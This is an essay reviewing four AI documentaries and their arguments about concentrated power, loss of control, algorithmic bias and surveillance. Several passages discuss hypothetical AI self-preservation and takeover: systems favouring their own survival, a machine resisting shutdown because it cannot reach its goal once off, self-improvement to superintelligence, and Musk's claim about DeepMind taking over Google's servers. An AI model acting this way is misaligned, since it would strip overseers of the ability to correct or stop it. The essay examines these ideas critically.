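# iHuman and other documentaries on the risks of AI

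## iHuman's case that AI gives too much power to too few

*iHuman* is a 2019 documentary by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei about artificial intelligence (AI), surveillance and power. Her central worry is concentration of power, the risk that a few companies or governments use AI to dominate everyone else. Three American documentaries focus on other dangers. Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) is mainly about loss of control, the risk that capable AI pursues its own goals and people can no longer correct or stop it. Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* (2020) is about algorithmic bias, where an automated system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. Jeff Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* (2020) is about the attention economy, the business of holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers. Hessen Schei's framing (what she presents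 as the problem, its cause and its remedy) is the widest, because she also covers the other three directors' worries and traces most of them to the same small group of owners.

### From children's screens to the AI industry

Hessen Schei made documentaries about children's screen use and drone warfare before she turned to AI. *Play Again* (2010) follows six teenagers who spend five to fifteen hours a day behind screens, according to the distributor Bullfrog Films, and then go on their first wilderness trip. While making it, she came across a gamer who had dropped out of high school, joined the military and quickly become a drone pilot, as she recalled in Women and Hollywood's *Hot Docs 2015 Women Directors*. His story gave her the idea for *Drone* (2014), a film about the CIA's drone war that features former American pilots and people in Pakistan who live under the aircraft. It won Norway's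 Amanda and Gullruten awards for best documentary.

Much of *iHuman*'s argument appears in what its director said earlier about her film *Drone*. She told Halfyard (2015), in *Hot Docs 2015 Interview*, that the gap between the weapons industry and the United Nations and other institutions meant to protect human rights was growing exponentially. She said about 100 countries had military drones, and she expected Russia and others to copy the American precedent of killing suspects abroad. *iHuman* extends to AI in general this pattern of a few powerful users adopting a technology before there are laws to govern it.

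She spent about five years on the film, with access to AI developers in the United States, Europe and China, according to Oslo Big Data Day's *Tonje Hessen Schei*. *iHUMAN*, from the sales agent Cinephil, lists backers including the Norwegian Film Institute, Arts Council Norway, the European Union's Creative Europe Media programme and the broadcasters NRK and ARTE/ZDF. The credits also name an impact producer and an outreach producer. People in these roles run an impact campaign, which consists of organised screenings, debates and teaching material meant to help a film change opinion or policy.

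The film seems to have turned out darker than its makers first planned. In their pitch to potential supporters, Good Pitch's *iHUMAN*, they promised to show AI improving health care and helping to meet the UN's sustainability goals, alongside its risks. The finished film spends a few sentences on these benefits. It premiered on 23 November 2019 at IDFA, the documentary festival in Amsterdam. The festival's page, IDFA's *iHuman*, describes interviewees ranging from the optimistic Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist it calls "the father of AI", to the cautious Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, and Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, is another main figure. The film has no presenter. Between interviews, an animated shape representing AI grows and changes.

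### From personal data to machines that protect themselves

The film opens with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, who says AI could solve all our problems or lead to total disaster, according to a summary in the Norwegian paper Ny Tid. Within minutes, an interviewee says that almost all AI development happens in a handful of big technology companies and a few large governments, and that its main purposes are "killing, spying, and brainwashing". The transcript in Piroddi's *iHuman (2019)* does not name the speakers. The interviewee uses "brainwashing" to mean advertising, which makes the claim less extreme than it sounds but also less precise.

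The argument starts from personal data. One speaker cites an IBM estimate that the average person left 500 megabytes of digital traces a day in 2012. With enough likes, card records and searches, software can infer a person's traits and predict their behaviour. Hessen Schei's example is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested the data of 50 million Facebook users and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. She interviews the psychologist Michal Kosinski, whose research the firm reportedly drew on. Her footage shows that the firm took the data and boasted about its methods, but not that its messages changed many votes.

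The film next covers social media feeds. One speaker calls Google and Facebook "high tech ad brokers". They earn money by keeping people on the screen and matching them with advertisers, so their software favours whatever holds attention, and political extremes and tribal feeling hold it well. The feeds also concentrate power, because one company with two billion users can move the opinions of millions by slightly changing its ranking.

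Hessen Schei then cuts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person can. Schmidhuber wants to give machines an artificial curiosity, so that they learn from their own exploration instead of being given tasks. In the film, the economic consequence follows almost by definition. If AGI does every job better and more cheaply, nobody has a reason to hire a person. The definition more or less implies that AGI would do the work better, but not that it would do it more cheaply, and in the same sequence the first AGIs are giant data centres that draw as much power as ten million homes.

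The film moves from jobs to the state. The CIA's venture capital fund, In-Q-Tel, was an early investor in Palantir, a data-analysis company whose founder Peter Thiel supported Trump. Palantir's software combines a person's address, workplace, relatives, travel and social media profile into a record that police, immigration authorities and intelligence agencies can search. Other American police forces use software to predict where crime will happen, and an interviewee explains why the predictions go wrong. Officers already stop Black and Hispanic people more often than white people, and records of those stops go into the software. Police then send more officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, which are added to the software as new evidence. This feedback loop is the film's main example of algorithmic bias.

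iHuman covers Project Maven in the most detail. The Pentagon had far more drone video than it could watch. Three teams of seven people, working constantly, got through only 15% of the footage from a sensor that filmed an entire city. In late 2017 Google took on the secret task of teaching software to find targets in footage from Iraq and Afghanistan. Most of its employees knew nothing of the contract, including some who worked on it. When the story came out, staff signed a petition and some resigned. Google told them the work was worth at most $9 million, but according to internal emails obtained by a reporter in the film, it expected as much as $250 million, plus a certification that would open the way to contracts worth up to $10 billion. This is the best-documented part of the film's argument, and it also explains Google's commercial motive, since Amazon and IBM were courting the same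 customers.

Software that finds targets still falls some way short of a weapon that chooses them, but Hessen Schei's interviewees move quickly from one to the other. One asks what would stop an army from switching to full autonomy once the hardware exists. A speaker on the military side says the United States does not want machines to decide whom to attack, but expects authoritarian rivals to have fewer scruples.

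iHuman shows these technologies combined in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where 13 million Turkic Muslims live. Cameras with face recognition, checkpoints, body scanners and QR codes outside homes cover the region. A programme called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform produces lists of people whom the authorities then send for political re-education. This is also predictive policing, but with no courts or newspapers to challenge it. The film then returns to Google and covers Dragonfly, its project for a censored search engine in China. Jack Poulson, who left the company and became a whistleblower, appears in the film. The resignation letter read out on screen cites the erosion of protections for dissidents, but the employee is more concerned about surveillance, because the Chinese partner company might control the blacklist of searches and see who had made them.

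A shorter passage covers deepfakes, computer-generated videos in which people appear to say or do things they never did. A researcher who works on face-swapping warns that the technique could get out of control, and mentions that government and military intelligence agencies fund much of the work.

Hessen Schei waits until near the end to ask what the machines themselves might want. Sutskever says developers must program the first AGIs correctly, or natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival above everything else. Business Doc Europe's *iHuman* also quotes this warning. He expects AGIs to treat people with the indifference people show to animals when they build a road, rather than with hatred. The same passage includes the argument that if several powers race to build AGI first, each will have less time to make sure that it cares about human beings.

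That sentence connects the film's two fears. In the Maven and China sequences, competition among a few firms and states keeps them from holding back, and with AGI it keeps them from checking their work properly. Better technology could in turn make a monopoly on power permanent, since Sutskever thinks AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". An interviewee adds that an AGI could take over the programming of AI and improve itself until it became a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

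Still, the two fears fit together less neatly than the editing suggests. One of the last speakers says that AI is neither good nor evil and will simply amplify the goals of whoever controls it. If so, the owners stay in charge, and the remedy is to bind them by law or replace them. But an AGI with goals of its own would escape its owners' control too, and handing it to an elected government would not help unless someone had first solved the technical problem of controlling it. Nobody in the film addresses this. Hessen Schei also has stronger evidence about firms and states than about AGI. For the former she has former employees, leaked emails and researchers who had interviewed people about the camps, while for AGI she has scientists reasoning about a machine that nobody had built.

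### Whether anyone could stop it

Schmidhuber thinks regulation cannot work. He says scientists are too curious to accept it, and armies will ignore it because each fears falling behind, with the Americans pointing to the Chinese and the Chinese to the Russians. This doesn't seem to trouble him. He describes himself as "not a very human-centric person" and as a stepping stone in the universe's progress towards greater complexity.

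The speakers who close the film instead call for international governance, arguing that some corporations now have more power than entire countries, and they insist that human rights must apply to the new technology as they did to the old. None of them describes the treaty or agency that would do this, or replies to Schmidhuber. They could have replied that fear of rivals explains why a country would hesitate to restrain itself alone, which is at least as much a reason for a common agreement as for giving up. The passage on AGI contains a version of this reply, the suggestion that several countries should build the system together.

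The experts in iHuman keep repeating that nobody can stop the development of AI. Ny Tid's reviewer rightly thought Hessen Schei should have challenged this "dangerous half-truth", which risks becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. She could have done so with her own Google stories. Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew the Maven contract, and in July 2019 it told a US Senate hearing that it had ended Dragonfly. Employees had protested before both decisions.

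Hessen Schei's own position is stricter than anything in the closing minutes. She explained it at the premiere in an interview with Business Doc Europe, which ran the interview again in 2020. After five years among the developers, she believed that AI would "very soon" be as smart as people or smarter, and she did not think her interviewees were delusional. She granted that AI might help to cure cancer, and said she had met Amnesty and Unicef staff who planned to use it. But she said that for now the challenges "totally outweighed" the benefits. She claimed that most of the money went into spying, brainwashing and killing, but gave no figures. She also said AI was already strengthening bias in hiring, insurance and policing. She did not think people should build it into the structures of society until they had solved the main problems.

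That amounts to a pause on deployment, which is not quite the same remedy as international governance. It would directly affect the police forces and insurers that buy AI, but only indirectly affect the laboratories that race to develop it. After the screening on 24 November, at a question-and-answer session that Edward Snowden joined by video link, she also said that a few young, white and very rich men were making decisions that affect most of humanity, as Business Doc Europe's *From Moscow to Amsterdam for AI* reported.

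### What the critics made of it

Reviewers mostly liked the interviews. Cath Clarke of *The Guardian*, who gave the film three stars out of five, called their range and calibre Hessen Schei's "real coup", in the extract on Rotten Tomatoes' *iHuman*. Taylor (2020), in *iHuman (2019)*, gave it four stars and admired the director's access. Ferrell (2020), in *iHUMAN*, considered Schmidhuber a highlight but thought some of the others added little. Ferrell's larger complaint was that the film took on more than it could handle in its running time and that parts of it felt superficial.

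The film's gloom put some reviewers off. Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review* (2020) called it "very bleak". The reviewer at One Room With A View found it a knowledgeable primer that worked as much like a horror film as a documentary, but missed a call to action. Climate documentaries at least lay out a way to avert disaster, the reviewer wrote, while this one left the viewer informed but powerless. 500 Days of Film's *iHuman* praises the film for "an urgent call to action", but the action is to talk about technology, so viewers who wanted practical steps would agree with One Room With A View.

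Cinema Bang objected to a one-sided "parade of people" painting a dark future, and thought that anyone with a rough idea of how Amazon or Netflix use algorithms would learn little. It thought a closing caption, which states that Google and Facebook refused to comment, made the imbalance more obvious. The charge of one-sidedness is about half right. Schmidhuber, Sutskever and the people behind a Chinese face-recognition platform all speak at length and clearly enjoy their work. But the film has no sceptic, and its optimists and pessimists both accept the industry's ambitions as realistic. One speaker concedes that many experienced machine-learning experts question when AGI will arrive, or whether it can arrive at all, but nobody makes their case.

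Some of *iHuman*'s material seemed familiar because many viewers had already seen *The Social Dilemma* on Netflix, although *iHuman* came out first. Clapper's review compares the two and calls *iHuman* a "matured version" that goes further into future uses of AI. It also describes the film as often unstimulating to look at, with interviews laid over long stretches of landscape.

### Military contracts since the film

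The film's claim that technology firms would slowly drift into military work has held up fairly well. After the Maven protests, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons, but it removed that exclusion several years later, in February 2025.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fits iHuman's case less well. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports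 that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Hessen Schei had warned about the two uses that Anthropic tried to exclude, so on the substance she looks prescient. But in her account of Maven, executives hid military work from reluctant employees, whereas here the company itself asked for limits and the state penalised it. Anthropic could not impose terms on the United States, whatever corporations can do to smaller countries. The case still offers little comfort to anyone who shares her worry about power in too few hands, because the court had to choose between a private company that sets limits on what an army may do with AI and an army that accepts no such limits.

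## Do You Trust This Computer? and the fear of losing control

Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* came out in April 2018, a year and a half before *iHuman*. Paine had earlier made *Who Killed the Electric Car?* and *Revenge of the Electric Car*. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018), Noel Murray found him far more sceptical about technological progress than in those films. The 78-minute film covers many of the same topics as *iHuman*, including personal data, jobs, weapons and elections. But Paine builds up to a different danger, an AI so capable that even its owners could not control it.

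### From mammograms to autonomous weapons

Paine starts with the benefits and gives them more time than Hessen Schei does. Brian Herman, a doctor, explains that software trained on a million mammograms reads a new one instantly, while a radiologist needs two minutes. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who has lost several relatives in car accidents, thinks automation could prevent almost all such accidents. Then Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the textbook most universities use, asks how a smarter machine could fail to be a better one. He came to think this view "a bit naïve", according to the dialogue list in The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer?*, and the rest of the film more or less explains why.

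Part of the explanation is how the machines learn. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research project, had a network of about a thousand computers watch YouTube for a week without telling it what to look for. One of its artificial neurons came to respond to human faces, and another to cats. Ng finds this delightful. It also means that engineers can build a working system without understanding how it works, as the psychologist Michal Kosinski points out later in the film.

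The writer James Barrat counts four million professional drivers and seven million data-entry workers in the United States, and expects them to lose their jobs soon. The surgeon Enrique Jacome is a more convincing witness. He now performs most of his hysterectomies with a robot he steers, and does about one open operation a year. He admits that he no longer remembers how to open patients. The robot has little intelligence and no goals of its own, yet he could not easily go back to working without it. Losing a skill like this is a more ordinary way to lose control than anything later in the film, and Paine doesn't return to it.

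Paine next visits people who teach machines to deal with feelings. Rana el Kaliouby's company Affectiva makes software that reads facial expressions, and she demonstrates it to first-graders by having them smile at a tablet. In Japan, Hiroshi Ishiguro has given his android Erica a few simple desires, such as for recognition, hoping that people will accept it as a friend. Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the TV series *Westworld*, expects machines to find human emotions "depressingly easy" to exploit.

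Russell's immediate worry is autonomous weapons. He thinks that once software can interpret a drone's video, building a drone that picks its own targets is a very easy step. He calls such drones weapons of mass destruction because they don't each need a human to guide them, so a single person with a program could attack a whole population. In July 2015, about 6,000 people signed an open letter calling for a ban. Russell says high-ranking officials have since been visiting him to explain how important American military dominance is. Peter Singer, an expert on military technology, doubts that scruples about a new weapon last. German submarine attacks horrified Americans and helped bring them into the First World War, but five hours after Pearl Harbor the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

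### Why nobody listens to the warning

Clips from the *Terminator* films, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *WarGames*, *The Matrix*, *RoboCop* and *Ex Machina* run through the film. Nolan says that with films like these, Hollywood has managed to "inoculate the general public" against the question by crying wolf so often that people have stopped paying attention. Even discussing it on camera makes him feel a little silly.

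Paine seems to want to use science fiction films while distancing his documentary from them. He includes Nolan's complaint that the subject reminds people of bad movies, but places it between clips of a robot stamping on a skull and a spaceship's computer refusing to open the doors. CleanTechnica's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* (2018) offers a kinder reading, that the clips show science is about to catch up with fiction. Singer gives the example of Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote a story before the First World War about submarines blockading civilian shipping. The Royal Navy laughed at him. Conan Doyle was right, but one correct prediction is little evidence of how often novelists and screenwriters get the future right.

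### How people might lose control

Paine builds his main argument from short interviews, leaving viewers to put the steps in order. The argument begins with the speed of progress. DeepMind, a laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had built a system that learned dozens of Atari games from only the picture and the score. Russell tells a private dinner of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to human existence, that if a newborn baby did this by late afternoon, its parents would think it was possessed. DeepMind then beat champions at the board game Go. Barrat adds that researchers will not stop when machines reach human level.

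A very capable machine could do great harm with a badly chosen goal. Russell imagines asking it to cure cancer, then discovering that its method conflicts with many other things people care about but the request left out. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, says an AI with a goal would destroy humanity without malice if humanity happened to be in the way, just as people build a road over an anthill without hating ants.

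Max Tegmark, who also opens *iHuman*, raises the obvious objection that all this might be decades or a century away. Russell answers with a story. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the best-known nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms. Leo Szilard read this the next morning, was annoyed, and within months had worked out how to make a nuclear chain reaction. Russell thinks three or four breakthroughs of that size might be enough for superintelligence. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is possible, but experts have also dismissed plenty of things that never happened, so today's sceptics may still be right.

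Tegmark's conclusion doesn't depend on predicting when superintelligence will arrive. He says that if it takes twenty years to learn how to keep AI beneficial, people should start today rather than wait until "some dudes drinking Red Bull" are about to turn the machine on. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely could accept this, as long as the research costs little compared with what is at stake.

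Russell's cancer example shows how a machine could do the wrong thing, but not why nobody could stop it. Sean Gourley, who runs the AI company Primer, says only that it is hard to unplug a system spread across the planet. Researchers usually argue instead that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being shut down, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Nobody in the film puts it this plainly, so a viewer might reasonably wonder why the engineers don't just turn the machine off.

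Towards the end, Paine looks for the same pattern in simpler software. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from hostile Twitter users and turned racist within 24 hours. Facebook's feed was meant to keep users engaged, and did so partly by spreading fake news. All three support Russell's point about badly chosen goals, but they are weaker evidence for loss of control. Microsoft simply took Tay offline. Facebook could have changed what its feed rewarded, and the main obstacle, as Hessen Schei would stress, was that attention brings in money. Kosinski is less critical of the company in Paine's film, saying that its engineers dislike fake news but cannot easily recognise it.

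The interviewees offer few remedies beyond the ban on autonomous weapons. Horvitz compares today's AI to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, expects machines beyond human control in about 65 years, and isn't sure worrying will help. Musk thinks people must merge with AI or fall behind. He had a commercial interest in the idea, since his company Neuralink was developing brain implants. The film closes with a caption about a multibillion-dollar industry with almost no regulations, but Paine never asks anyone what the regulations should be.

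### The same experts in both films

Tegmark, Russell and Kosinski appear in both films, and some passages are nearly interchangeable.

| Subject | *Do You Trust This Computer?* | *iHuman* |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 500 megabytes per person per day in 2012; on paper, one day's data would reach the sun four times over | The same estimate and the same stack of paper, plus a forecast of 62 gigabytes a day by 2025 |
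| Indifference | Musk: road-builders don't hate the ants whose hill they destroy | Sutskever: people love animals but don't ask their permission to build a highway |
| Permanent rule | Musk: AI could become an "immortal dictator" | Sutskever: AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships" |
| Autonomous weapons | Gourley: the United States won't build them, but China and Russia might | A military speaker: authoritarian rivals will have fewer scruples |
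| Superintelligence | Tegmark: the last invention people ever have to make | An unnamed speaker: the last invention people ever need to make |

Anyone who watches both might take the agreement as confirmation, but to some extent it is the same few people repeating themselves.

Musk's anthill and Sutskever's highway are similar analogies with different implications. Musk's ants die because they are in the way of one particular goal. Sutskever's animals may well survive, and people may even be fond of them, but they have no say. Sutskever also puts more weight on competition among AIs and among the developers racing to build them, whereas in Paine's film the trouble starts with one person's badly chosen objective.

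The two dictators differ more. Musk begins with a company or small group that builds a superintelligence and takes over the world, but by the end of the same answer the dictator is the AI itself, which never dies. Sutskever lists dictatorships alongside fake news, cyberattacks and automated weapons, which suggests he means human rulers using AI to stay in power. Their remedies also conflict. Musk wants to "democratise" AI so that nobody has a monopoly, while Sutskever wants several countries to build AGI together. Spreading the technology would make it harder for anyone to dominate, but it could also produce the race that Sutskever fears, and neither director asks about this.

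Musk and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI with others. According to court documents described by The Decoder, OpenAI's leaders worried in 2017 that Musk could gain "unilateral absolute control" if he ran a planned subsidiary. He left the board in February 2018, two months before audiences heard him warn about a small group with a godlike AI.

The films differ on who is responsible. Paine's film mentions Google constantly, mostly as a giant that may not know what it is becoming. Hessen Schei presents a whistleblower, leaked emails and named contracts. She also interviews human rights lawyers, whereas most of Paine's speakers are founders, researchers and writers. Her film includes a long sequence on surveillance in Xinjiang, while Paine's interviewees mention China only as a possible builder of autonomous weapons.

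Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* complained that Paine never pressed these people about their own work. The classroom scene leaves out that Affectiva was developing its emotion-reading software to help companies target consumers. Gourley had worked on algorithms to predict insurgent activity in Iraq, and Primer's first customers included Walmart and In-Q-Tel, the CIA fund in Hessen Schei's story about Palantir, but Paine used him to talk about the jobs other people would lose.

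### Musk's claim about Google's servers

Musk's most specific allegation is that DeepMind's AI had administrator-level access to Google's servers to save energy in its data centres. He says that with "a little software update", the AI could take over the whole Google system and look at everyone's data.

Neither Google nor DeepMind seems to have answered him directly. The nearest thing to a reply was *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), which described the system on DeepMind's website four months after the film. From 2016 the system had only recommended ways to save energy, which people then carried out. The new version controlled the cooling directly, under the supervision of the data centre's operators. According to details quoted by ITWeb, every five minutes the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different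 combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chooses the best ones that meet a set of safety constraints. The local control system then checks the chosen actions.

Controlling the cooling gives a system far less power than administrator access to the servers, and nothing in this account suggests that a small update would give it that access. Musk was also not a neutral observer. In a February 2016 email, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he told his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and might beat them. But he was right about the general direction, since within about two years engineers went from taking the system's advice on cooling to letting it control the cooling directly.

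### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Paine gives Cambridge Analytica more credit than it deserved. In his film, the Swiss journalist Hannes Grassegger describes individual targeting as a weapon, and the firm's head, Alexander Nix, boasts of having thousands of data points on every American adult. Nolan says the company "allegedly" used AI to push through both Trump's election and Brexit, and that both trace back to a Stanford professor's software, if people believe the hype. The professor, Kosinski, replies that in 2013 he had only described what was possible and warned against it. *iHuman* also cuts to the Brexit campaign, but lets Kosinski say that hundreds of companies use such methods.

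The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. Its October 2020 report, *ICO investigation into use of personal information and political influence*, found that Cambridge Analytica had bought huge amounts of commercial data, mainly about American voters, and combined it with Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, another Cambridge academic. The firm built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, and some of its staff worried about what their leaders were claiming in public. The regulator found no involvement in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. The Facebook data covered American voters, so it would have been no use in the referendum, as BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says* explains.

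This falls short of an acquittal, though some people took it as one. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, the former MP Ian Lucas (2020) stressed that the same letter confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump's 2016 campaign. The regulator also criticised the firm's data practices.

The regulator's letter doesn't settle whether the targeting changed votes. Truth on the Market's *Seven Things Netflix’s ‘The Great Hack’ Gets Wrong* (2019), a critique of another documentary about the scandal, calls the firm's product snake oil. It cites the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who concluded in 2018 that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, roughly no effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. Their finding makes a decisive effect in 2016 unlikely, though it is weaker evidence about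 party primaries or referendums. Kosinski's research can still be sound, because software may well infer a person's character from Facebook likes even if no one knows how to change that person's vote.

### Five years, or fifteen

Near the end of the film, Musk says "We have five years" and adds that he is certain superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime. He doesn't say what happens after five years. If he meant that superintelligence would arrive by the spring of 2023, he was wrong, since GPT-4, which came out that March, was not more capable than every human being.

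By December 2026 the gap is much smaller. AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents complete only 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

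If that happens, Musk's forecast will have been about five years too early and the one in *iHuman* slightly too cautious. One of the film's speakers, apparently Sutskever, expected dramatically more intelligent systems with an "astronomical" impact in 10 or 15 years, or between 2029 and 2034. That forecast is vaguer than Musk's but looks better. Another speaker in the film gives a range of five to a hundred years for human-level AI, which is too wide to be much of a forecast.

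The best short-term prediction in either film may be one by David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. He told Paine that within three to five years a computer would learn by itself how to build understanding. ChatGPT appeared four and a half years later, although people still argue about whether such systems understand anything. Barrat's prediction that Baxter, a factory robot, would replace three minimum-wage workers did not hold up as well. Baxter's manufacturer closed six months after the film's release. Nonfics had predicted that the film would be largely obsolete within months, which was about right for examples like Baxter.

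### Was the film misleading?

Critics generally found the film easy to follow but rather thin. The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* praised the clear explanations but said Paine kept things "awfully simple", and Flick Filosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review* called it scattershot. *The Hollywood Reporter*'s review was warmer and called the film more thoughtful than some earlier ones on the subject. *The Verge*'s critic was the harshest, finding it engaging but "more misleading than informative", according to the extract in Telescope Film's *Do You Trust this Computer?*.

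That is fair for some scenes. The claims about DeepMind's access and about Brexit leave a false impression. So does a scene in which Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, calls it "spooky" that his system learned to track faces without training. Ng had explained the same effect much earlier in the film, using cats as the example.

But Paine also includes people who dispute the hype about AI. Scott Phoenix, an AI entrepreneur, says Google's algorithms are largely technology from the 1980s, and that Watson doesn't understand its own answers. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford says nobody has any idea what it would mean for a robot to be conscious. Russell and Tegmark simplify the argument that people could lose control of AI without distorting it, and neither relies on Musk's five-year timeline or on claims about what DeepMind could do to Google's servers.

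## Coded Bias and The Social Dilemma on harm from systems already in use

In 2020 Shalini Kantayya and Jeff Orlowski each released a documentary about AI that was already doing harm, though it was not especially advanced. Kantayya's *Coded Bias* covers software that identifies and scores people, and Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* covers software that chooses what people see on social media. Both use clips from the *Terminator* films, as Chris Paine did, but only to contrast them with real AI. One of Kantayya's interviewees calls Hollywood's thinking robots "totally imaginary" and says that real AI is narrow and "just math". In Orlowski's film Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, says people who picture killer robots miss the AI that "already runs today's world". The description of AI as narrow is less accurate now that a single model can write software, translate and hold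 a conversation, but neither director's argument depends on it.

### From a white mask to Gender Shades

In 2015 Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, was building a mirror that would lay an image of a lion or the tennis player Serena Williams over her reflection. The software had to find her face through a webcam, but it mostly failed until she put on a white mask, she recounts in PBS's transcript of *Coded Bias*. She then looked at the photo collections that developers use to train such software and found mostly men and mostly people with lighter skin.

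Kantayya follows Buolamwini to the US Congress. The director told Prism (2020) that her fascination with science fiction makes her want to know what is real and what is "sheer magical thinking". Buolamwini suits that purpose because her research relies on measurement.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Existing test sets could easily hide poor performance on darker skin, since about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. So the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold many of the seats. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer.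 The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. In spring 2017 they ran the portraits through all three products and recorded how often each one got the gender wrong.

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
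| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The products were right 88 to 94% of the time overall, which a company could have advertised as good. But portraits of darker-skinned women, 21% of the total, accounted for at least 61% of the mistakes.

The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting, so poor photographs might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones and covered the widest range of skin types. In that set, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. The researchers were cautious about the cause, suggesting that darker skin may go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training data.

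Guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them, which is what the police want to do. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji later found similar gaps in Amazon's software, an Amazon vice-president objected that facial analysis and facial recognition were "completely different". Buolamwini replies in the film that this doesn't even make sense. She dismisses the objection a little too quickly, because *Gender Shades* left open whether the gaps would carry over to identification.

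Still, the evidence on identification went against Amazon too. When the ACLU, a civil liberties group, ran members of Congress through Amazon's recognition software, it wrongly matched 28 of them with mug shots, and 11 of the 28 were people of colour. Truthout's *Facial Recognition Technology and AI Are Tainted With Racial Bias* cites a study in which face recognition misidentified African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. That study dates from around the film's premiere, and its ratio may no longer hold for the systems police use in 2026. IBM, for example, improved its results for darker-skinned women soon after Buolamwini sent the company her findings.

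More accurate software would not satisfy Kantayya. "Even if I'm perfectly classified, that just enables surveillance," Buolamwini says. Devika Girish of *The New York Times*, in a review quoted by PBS, also took this to be the film's larger argument.

### People who challenged a machine's verdict

Kantayya's strongest scenes are with people who had something to lose. Mr Santos, a Houston teacher, had twice won a Teacher of the Year award when a "value-added model", a partly secret formula for estimating a teacher's contribution to pupils' results, rated him a bad teacher. His union sued, arguing that a school district cannot reach such a conclusion without telling the teacher how. In 2017 a judge let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial, and the district settled. An interviewee in the film overstates the ruling, saying the judge found that the district had violated the teachers' right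 to due process.

In Coded Bias, an algorithm rated a Philadelphia woman high-risk even though she had been out of prison for four years, had a job and had received two commendations from the city. She had to report to her probation officer every week, and the officer told her there was no way to take anything positive into account. Someone in the film points out that the weekly visits could have made her lose her job, and that losing it might have made her high-risk in reality.

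Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn fought their landlord's plan to install face recognition. The management was already sending tenants photographs of themselves, circled and marked with their apartment number, when it thought they had broken a rule. The landlord withdrew his application, but the tenants wanted a law because he could apply again.

In London, Kantayya follows the campaign group Big Brother Watch as the police scan crowds from a green van. Officers fine a man after he covers his face. They also stop a 14-year-old schoolboy, search him and take his fingerprints, and after 10 or 15 minutes conclude that he is the wrong person. The group says 98% of the system's matches were wrong. That is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of passers-by who were wrongly flagged. If 10,000 people pass the van and ten of them are wanted, software that wrongly flags just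 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. Even with fairly accurate software, a high share of false alerts is likely whenever police look for a few suspects in a large crowd.

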